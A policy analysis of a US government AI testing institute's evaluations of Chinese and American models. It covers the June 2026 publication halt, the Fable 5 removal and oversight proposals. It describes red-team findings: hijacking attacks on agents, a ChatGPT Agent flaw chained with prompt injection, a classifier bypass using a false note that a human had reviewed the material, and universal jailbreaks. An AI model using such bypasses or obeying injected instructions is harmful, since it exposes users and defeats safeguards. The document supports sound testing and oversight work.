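TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the institute ran the models' weights itself instead of using the developers' services. This was the right way to test DeepSeek for businesses that host their own copy, but the results may not apply to people using DeepSeek's app, which could have extra filters.

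The institute also measured censorship, as the AI Action Plan requires. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the problem. Censorship matters to a publisher or a school, but it doesn't affect whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

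The American reference model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model at similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month lag

CAISI (2026) reported on 1 May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. The method closely resembles the mixed model in NIST's statistical guide. If a model's ability is θ and a task's difficulty is δ, the model's chance of solving the task is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). The institute rescales ability so that a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task.

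V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The statistical error is small. If the American frontier rose 460 points in eight months, or about 57 points a month, V4 Pro's margin of error of 28 points either way equals about two weeks of progress.

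The choice of benchmarks matters far more. On the ones DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were only two months old. Even in the institute's own set, it came within six points of GPT-5.5 on every science and mathematics test. It fell 33 to 39 points behind on three other tests, which covered hacking, abstract reasoning and rewriting programs in a different programming language. The eight-month figure is therefore an average of near-equality in some subjects and a much longer lag in others.

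The institute's choice of benchmarks is still more credible than DeepSeek's, because the institute committed to them before seeing the results and two of the nine used tasks that aren't public. The evaluation is weakest on hacking, the subject officials care about most, because the report lists only one hacking benchmark and the institute estimated V4 Pro's score on it from a subset of the tasks.

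The institute elicited the models' abilities more evenly than in 2024, giving every model the same simple agent and token budget. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science test to check its setup. But the budget for the hacking tests was 1 million tokens, with input tokens counting for less than output tokens. UK AISI has found that tight token limits hold back the newest models most, so the real American lead may have been larger than measured.

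This time DeepSeek did better on cost. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive across the seven. The comparison covers only tasks that both models solved, so the result could differ for a user who also pays for failed attempts.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the Chinese model similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in hacking, which implies lags of about six months overall and four in hacking.

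A change in the tests could explain part of the narrowing from eight months to six. The 15 benchmarks behind the GLM estimate include none on abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done badly. But outside evidence also suggests that the gap narrowed, at least in cyber capabilities. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI's analysis found the gap between open and closed models in this area had shrunk during the year.

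GLM-5.2 was still far behind the best American models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, it scored 21.4 percent, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 for Mythos Preview. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, had placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the institute found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

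The security results were mixed, which made them more useful. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, although automated attacks tailored to each model broke it sooner than they broke the closed American models. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building exploits as an agent. Testing only the 30 requests would have suggested that its hacking safeguards worked.

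In its safeguard comparison, the institute tested American models with their companies' external filters switched on and Chinese models without any, because that is how each would normally run. This is fair to a buyer choosing between the two, but it can't show which developer trained its model to be safer. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so the results understate what a determined attacker could get from such a model.

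On 23 July the institute published a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the British. It appeared a week after the model went on sale and four days before the latest date Moonshot had given for posting the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
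| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Tasks in which the model gained full control over what code ran | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate from 0.3 to 45 percent, but a single success was enough to show that a model whose weights were about to become public could take over a small, weakly defended network by itself. The average step reached is a rougher measure. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the steps aren't equal amounts of work, and the later ones take longer and need more specialist knowledge. A model that reaches step 17 has therefore done less than half the work.

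The testers called the assessment preliminary and did not estimate Kimi K3's lag in months. They based the model's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone and widened its margin of error accordingly, which was the right way to handle a rushed test.

GLM-5.2's own score on ExploitBench is harder to explain. It was 21.4 percent in the institute's report on that model, with a standard error of 0.9, but 24 percent in the Kimi K3 assessment later that month. The difference is nearly three standard errors, so something in the setup probably changed, as with Sonnet in 2024. The error bars aren't comparable either, because those on the GLM-5.2 benchmark charts show one standard error, while those for Kimi K3 show a 95 percent interval, which is about twice as wide.

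Outsiders could repeat only the Chinese half of these comparisons. Most of the capability benchmarks are public, and anyone with enough processors can run the Chinese models. But the institute tested the American models with the companies' external filters switched off, to measure their full ability, and the public can't get those versions. Only the institute, its partners or the developers can check the American scores.

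### Flaws the testers found in company products

The clearest evidence that the institute's work makes anyone safer comes from its July 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. The institute used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes two previously unknown flaws. The testers first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack on the model, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer OpenAI's agent was using and impersonated the customer on any website where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

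Finding that attack took knowledge of both ordinary hacking and AI, and a capability benchmark wouldn't have revealed it. The discovery also came from a continuing relationship rather than a single test before launch. UK AISI had a similar arrangement with OpenAI on biological safeguards. It met the company about once a week and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to product changes.

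The US institute and UK AISI both tested the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) doesn't separate the two institutes' findings. In one attack, testers got past a classifier by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched the weakness. Another jailbreak disguised harmful conversations so well that the company redesigned the underlying safeguards instead of fixing only that case. An automated system had refined a third jailbreak, which Anthropic was still using to improve its defenses.

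The companies published both accounts on the same day and had reason to present the partnership as a success. A flaw that a company declined to fix probably wouldn't appear in either.

### Do the evaluations serve trade policy?

The first DeepSeek report drew the harshest criticism. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, an essay on a personal website, Hartford calls the report a "hit piece" that is about control, not security, and stresses that it contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data.

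Officials made the charge easy to believe. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* highlighted the phrase "adversary AI". In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His department publishes the tests, but it also promotes American products and runs export controls, so it benefits when a Chinese model does badly. NIST also says the institute's duties include helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

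Axios quoted one defense of the results, which was that they confirmed long-standing warnings that Chinese models are easier to subvert. That supports the finding but doesn't answer the complaint about motive. The institute's later work answers it better. In 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's new model was cheaper than its closest American rival on most tests, that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack, and that Kimi K3 could complete a network attack that every model had once failed. An office writing what it was told to write would probably have left those results out. UK AISI also put its name to the Kimi K3 assessment, and Britain has less to gain from American export policy.

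Hartford's point about backdoors is a fair reply to Lutnick, whose conclusion went further than the measurements supported. But it doesn't weaken the hijacking results, because an agent that follows a stranger's instructions is dangerous whether or not anyone planted a backdoor.

The stronger complaint is that all five evaluations the institute has published since 2024 are of Chinese models. It has tested American models throughout that period and uses them for comparison in these reports, but it has published no report devoted to one since its report on o1. Even if every measurement is accurate, readers learn about Chinese models' weaknesses from the government and about American models' weaknesses mostly from the companies that make them. The institute could correct this by publishing a report in the same format on at least one released American model for each Chinese one.

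### Measures an overseer could apply

NIST plans to judge the institute by how many reports it publishes. A congressional committee or an inspector general could learn more from four other figures, some of which are already partly available in the public record.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What is public so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of major releases tested | Models tested before release, divided by all those on a list the overseer draws up | No figure |
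| Days from access to report | Separate counts for the first warning to the developer, the report to officials and publication | From release to publication: 28 days for Sonnet, 36 for Kimi K2 Thinking, 7 for Kimi K3 |
| Gap to the best outside result | The best credible outside score within 90 days, minus the institute's score on the same tasks | The institute says its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' |
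| Findings that led to a fix | Serious flaws fixed and retested, divided by serious flaws reported | Two of two for ChatGPT Agent; no total |

The institute could easily inflate the share of releases it tests by running shallow tests. The overseer should count a model as tested only if the institute ran at least one long agent task on it and read the transcripts. The overseer should also count separately the models that developers refuse to offer for testing. If developers release 20 major models in a year and offer the institute 15, and the institute tests 12, coverage is 60 percent. Developers withheld five of the eight untested models, and the institute didn't get to the other three.

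Judging the institute's speed requires clear dates. The cover of the GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, but the text cites a share price from 17 July, so the report took at least 31 days to reach its final form. The time to the first warning matters most, because a developer can act on a two-page note while the full report is still in review. A committee that watched only the publication date would reward the institute for rushing the analysis.

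The best check on elicitation is the gap between the institute's results and those of outsiders. A small gap is normal, since outsiders have more time and sometimes more money. But if the institute reports that a model solves 30 percent of a set of hacking tasks and a university team gets 60 percent from the same version a month later, the institute gave officials a false picture. For safeguards, the overseer could compare the jailbreaks the institute found with those that outsiders reported in the first three months. If the institute found ten and missed 30, it caught a quarter of the known ones.

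Of the four measures, the number of flaws fixed is the closest to a real benefit, but counting fixes alone would encourage the institute to report trivial flaws. Someone other than the finder should grade how serious each flaw is, and the institute should attack the repaired product again before calling it fixed. The measure doesn't work for open-weight models, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

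Given the shifting scores for Sonnet and GLM-5.2, the institute could also keep an old open-weight model and rerun it on the same tasks whenever it changes its agent or its scoring. This would take only a few days of work a year. If the old model's score moves by ten points, the new setup caused the change, and readers should allow for that before they compare reports.

The overseer should get all these figures for unpublished evaluations too. The institute could give a committee the details privately and publish only the totals, which would reveal nothing about an unreleased model.

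## Reporting results and getting them used

The US institute may report a result to the developer, other federal agencies, the officials who decide what the government does about a model, and the public. If a new model takes over the network in 20 percent of attempts during the test on a simulated hospital network, each of these audiences needs something different from that finding.

| Audience | What it needs to know | When |
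|---|---|---|
| Developer | The exact model version, prompts and transcripts, so that engineers can repeat the attack | The same day |
| Other agencies | The techniques the model used, so that CISA can tell hospitals what to fix | Before trusted partners or customers get the model |
| Officials who decide | How much the model adds to what attackers can already do, how sure the testers are, and what would reduce the danger | Before the decision, in a page or two |
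| The public | How the model compares with others, what the test left out, and whether the developer fixed the problem | At release, or once a fix is in place |

The version for officials is the hardest to write. If a new model succeeds 20 percent of the time and one already on sale succeeds 18 percent of the time, holding back the new one protects almost nobody, even though 20 percent sounds alarming. If the older model succeeds only 1 percent of the time, a delay may be worthwhile. Both models' success rates belong on the first page, because officials who see only the new model's rate can't tell a new danger from an existing one. That seems to have been part of the problem in June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market.

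### What to publish and what to hold back

Some details of a test are dangerous to publish. A working jailbreak is useful to attackers until the developer blocks it, or indefinitely if the model is open-weight. Companies withhold such details. The safeguards chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarizes a longer internal report and omits information that could help attackers. OpenAI also wrote four scenarios for new biological threats and showed them only to selected outsiders.

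Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. They don't want rivals to learn about unreleased models, and as long as testing is voluntary, a company that worries too much is being disclosed can stop taking part.

Officials can bury or exaggerate an unpublished finding, and other scientists can't correct it. If the institute hadn't published both of its reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, outsiders wouldn't know that the model's scores shifted between them. Publication also partly makes up for the institute's lack of legal powers, since a developer can ignore a private warning more easily than one its customers have read.

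The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, shares the data and sets safety standards. Publishing the details of AI tests is riskier than publishing crash data, because some of those details could help someone build a weapon. But most readers of an AI test don't need the prompts, just as car buyers can use a safety rating without the engineering files.

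The institute should publish a summary of each test of a released model and put the dangerous details in a restricted annex. The summary would give the model version, the question tested, the score with its margin of error, the comparison model and what was not tested. The annex would contain the prompts, transcripts and working attacks. It would go to the developer, the agencies that need it and the congressional oversight committees.

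OpenAI's card shows that this can work even for an embarrassing finding. It reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests, in every round of testing GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards. The testers often needed only hours and expected to find more. Readers can tell how serious the weakness was, but the card doesn't explain how to exploit it.

Without rules, the annex will grow, because it is easier for an official to restrict an awkward paragraph than to defend it. Whoever removes something from the summary should record what harm this prevents, and the restriction should expire on a set date unless someone renews it. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a software flaw before they publish, and the same period would suit most jailbreaks. Weapons details and attacks on open-weight models should stay restricted for longer.

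Testers can also publish scores while keeping the questions secret. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a 600-question chemistry benchmark that it developed with the institute. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50 percent accurate, with the best reaching about 67 percent. The models usually answered questions even when they identified a possible harmful use. Developers can use that result to improve their safeguards, and it offers very little help to someone planning a poisoning.

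### The halt of June 2026

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to stop publishing reports on its model reviews (summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The officials called this a pause while agencies carried out the executive order of 2 June. The institute would keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

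A better argument for a pause is that published scores could help reveal the classified threshold for hacking ability created by the June order. If outsiders learned which models the NSA had placed above the threshold, a foreign developer could estimate it from those models' published hacking scores. But the institute could deal with that by publishing hacking results in broad bands, without pausing its reports on other subjects.

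On 26 June, Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Budd 2026). He supported the NSA's role but asked them to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible." He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the institute's reports on DeepSeek help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

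OpenAI called for a stronger institute the week before the halt became public. By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the office more money and support, according to the Associated Press. That month, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

The halt was narrower than those questions implied. In July the institute published its assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. In the autumn it issued the incident guidance with the NSA and CISA, worked with Scale on DualChem, and released a draft guide to measuring uplift. None of these was a government assessment of an American model, but the institute hadn't published one since December 2024, so the halt can't be the only reason for their absence.

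The dates also fit poorly with a pause for the executive order. The order's framework was due by 1 August, so the reports should have resumed after that. But both assessments came out before the deadline, and NIST had listed no new ones by mid-November. Most likely, officials made an exception for Chinese models, and the institute has since either lost the exception or finished nothing it could publish. The gap proves little by itself, since the institute had earlier gone nine months without a model report. The administration could resolve the question by stating which reports the institute may publish.

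### The removal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On the day the halt became public, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the company told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a White House call about something else, and officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but he also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

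Accounts of 12 June conflict. An administration official said that colleagues spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that it received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat," with no details, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it.

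That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national, including one living in the United States, could use the models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it had cut off all users by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick's letter cited the danger that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report summarized in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a letter can cite a general fear of foreign spies without identifying which flaw the company should fix.

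The jailbreak may not have been the main reason for the controls. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable launched. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organizations that would get access to its earlier Mythos model, and officials approved the list. Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of having ties to China.

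On the available evidence, the jailbreak was minor. It essentially meant asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of security practitioners also considered the controls misguided.

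The institute could probably have made that comparison in a day or two. Nobody outside the government knows whether it did, and the secondhand accounts of its work point in different directions:

- Transformer reports that the institute seems to have tested the model shortly before the shutdown, with little effect on the decision.
- Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the institute, according to S&P Global (2026).
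- Anthropic says that the institute's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

If Kessler and Anthropic are both right, the department restricted a model whose safeguards its own testers admired. But the testers may have formed that opinion only after the shutdown, or officials may have worried more about Mythos, which had fewer safeguards. A published summary could have settled the question, but the institute was no longer allowed to issue one, as the public had learned three days before the shutdown.

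Chris Fall, then the institute's director, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. But Transformer credits Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, with pressing the Commerce Department to help restore access. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organizations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day, after nearly three weeks.

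Officials had reason to move fast, because a company with a large stake in Anthropic had warned them about a hole in the safeguards of a model exceptionally good at hacking, and a full test takes weeks. A short hold while testers check such a warning can be sensible, but officials announced no end date for this one. According to press accounts, they insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with present methods.

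Other companies couldn't learn much from the episode either. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government didn't publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The department had used a private letter, which tells one company that it needs an export license. Kessler said that such letters don't require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments.

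### The delay of GPT-5.6

By 25 June, while Fable was still offline, the offices of Cairncross and Kratsios had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick, who spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI agreed to a limited preview and told the government who was taking part.

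This time the institute carried out additional tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, a source told Axios. On 7 July the source said the administration had approved the release, and the model went on general sale two days later. A White House official denied the approval, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

The official was right about the law, since the June order rules out mandatory licensing. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products, so it could hardly treat the request as optional. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they don't follow the order's voluntary process.

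Transformer treats the institute as peripheral to both decisions. For GPT-5.6, that seems right about the institute's authority, since other people asked for the delay and ended it. But it seems to understate the institute's work, since the institute tested the model. The government hasn't published the results, so outsiders can't tell whether worse results would have prolonged the delay.

The two decisions are hard to reconcile. Officials forced Fable off the market over a narrow jailbreak, although no tester had found a universal one. They let GPT-5.6 go on sale after UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round and expected more.

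There may be good reasons for the difference. OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, and the British testers could see parts of the safeguards that ordinary attackers can't. Fable's underlying model may also have been more dangerous once someone got past its safeguards. But without a published standard, the difference can look like favoritism, especially after the administration's long fight with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks denied the earlier Pentagon dispute had anything to do with the controls. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's contradictory impulses and openness to outside interests undermine trust in its ability to oversee AI.

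### How British findings get used

In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card listed a section on the American institute's cyber tests in its contents, next to one on UK AISI's. The GPT-5.6 card in July had four sections on UK AISI's work and none on the American institute's, though both had tested the model. The halt may be the reason, if officials also applied it to company documents. Another possible reason is that OpenAI had finished most of the card before the institute's extra tests ended.

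UK AISI influences products mainly through repeated rounds of testing and repair, as it did with OpenAI's biological safeguards. For GPT-5.6, the testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's automated safety monitor, the exact wording of its policies and the classifiers' live decisions. They had also tested the previous model, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for that test.

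UK AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency that helps organizations defend their networks. Test results on a model's hacking ability can therefore be useful even if the developer does nothing about them. CISA could do the same in the United States if it had enough staff.

UK AISI has no regulatory powers, so its influence depends on companies' consent. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though the testers expected to find similar jailbreaks, and Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting them test it first.

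### Tying results to decisions

Officials could agree before a test which results would lead to which actions. OpenAI already sets some warning levels of this kind for itself. In one biology test, a model must predict which designed proteins will bind to a target. OpenAI set the warning level at 30 percent, based on a survey of 20 independent experts and the judgment of its own specialists. GPT-5.6 scored 7.6 percent.

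The industry has no agreed scale for jailbreaks. After the June shutdown Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, using four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily other people could find it

How the scores are combined will matter a great deal. Suppose each runs from 1 to 5, with 5 the most worrying. The Fable jailbreak might get 1, 1, 5 and 4, for an average of 2.75. A jailbreak that gave experts major new abilities in many kinds of attack, but took weeks of skilled work, might get 5, 4, 1 and 1. The average is the same, but the second jailbreak would be far more useful to a foreign intelligence service that has the people and time for the work. The first criterion should therefore come before the others.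 A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do shouldn't lead to restrictions, however easy it is to use.

Developers could tune a model to score just below a threshold, and a threshold loses its meaning when the test behind it becomes too easy. The companies drafting the jailbreak scale also have an interest in a lenient one. The institute should test the scale itself and review it at least twice a year.

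Officials could keep the hacking threshold classified and still publish what happens when a model exceeds it. The White House's unpublished August framework may contain such rules. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

Congress could also require a written reply to serious findings. The National Transportation Safety Board can't order safety changes, but the transportation secretary must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days. For a frontier model, a one-week deadline would be more useful. The developer would have to say whether it will fix the flaw, and by what date. An official who restricted a model, or ended a restriction, would have to explain how the institute's result affected the decision. This requirement wouldn't have stopped Lutnick in June, but it would have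 given Congress a document to question him about.

Replies can turn into boilerplate, and company lawyers will be reluctant to admit a flaw in writing. Keeping developers' replies confidential would help with that reluctance. In an emergency, officials could act first and explain within days. Requiring developers to reply could also discourage them from volunteering for tests, so Congress should start by requiring replies from officials, who can't opt out. Anthropic has meanwhile promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing.

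The Federation of American Scientists proposes a law making the institute's director the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director could submit threat assessments for the President's Daily Brief, call emergency meetings of the council's senior committees, and issue warnings through channels like those the government uses for terrorism.

With these powers, the director could get an urgent finding to the president within hours. But the June decisions suggest that access isn't enough. Fall had a technical briefing and met the people involved, yet Bessent, Wiles and others had far more influence. A director who can summon cabinet officials also becomes a political figure, and a president will be tempted to choose one for loyalty. And after too many false alarms, officials would learn to ignore the warnings.

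A narrower rule would keep much of the benefit. Before the government restricts a frontier model or lifts a restriction, the National Security Council would have to hear from a scientist who worked on the institute's test about the result and how the model compares with those already on sale. If there was no time beforehand, the briefing would have to take place within three days, or the restriction would lapse.
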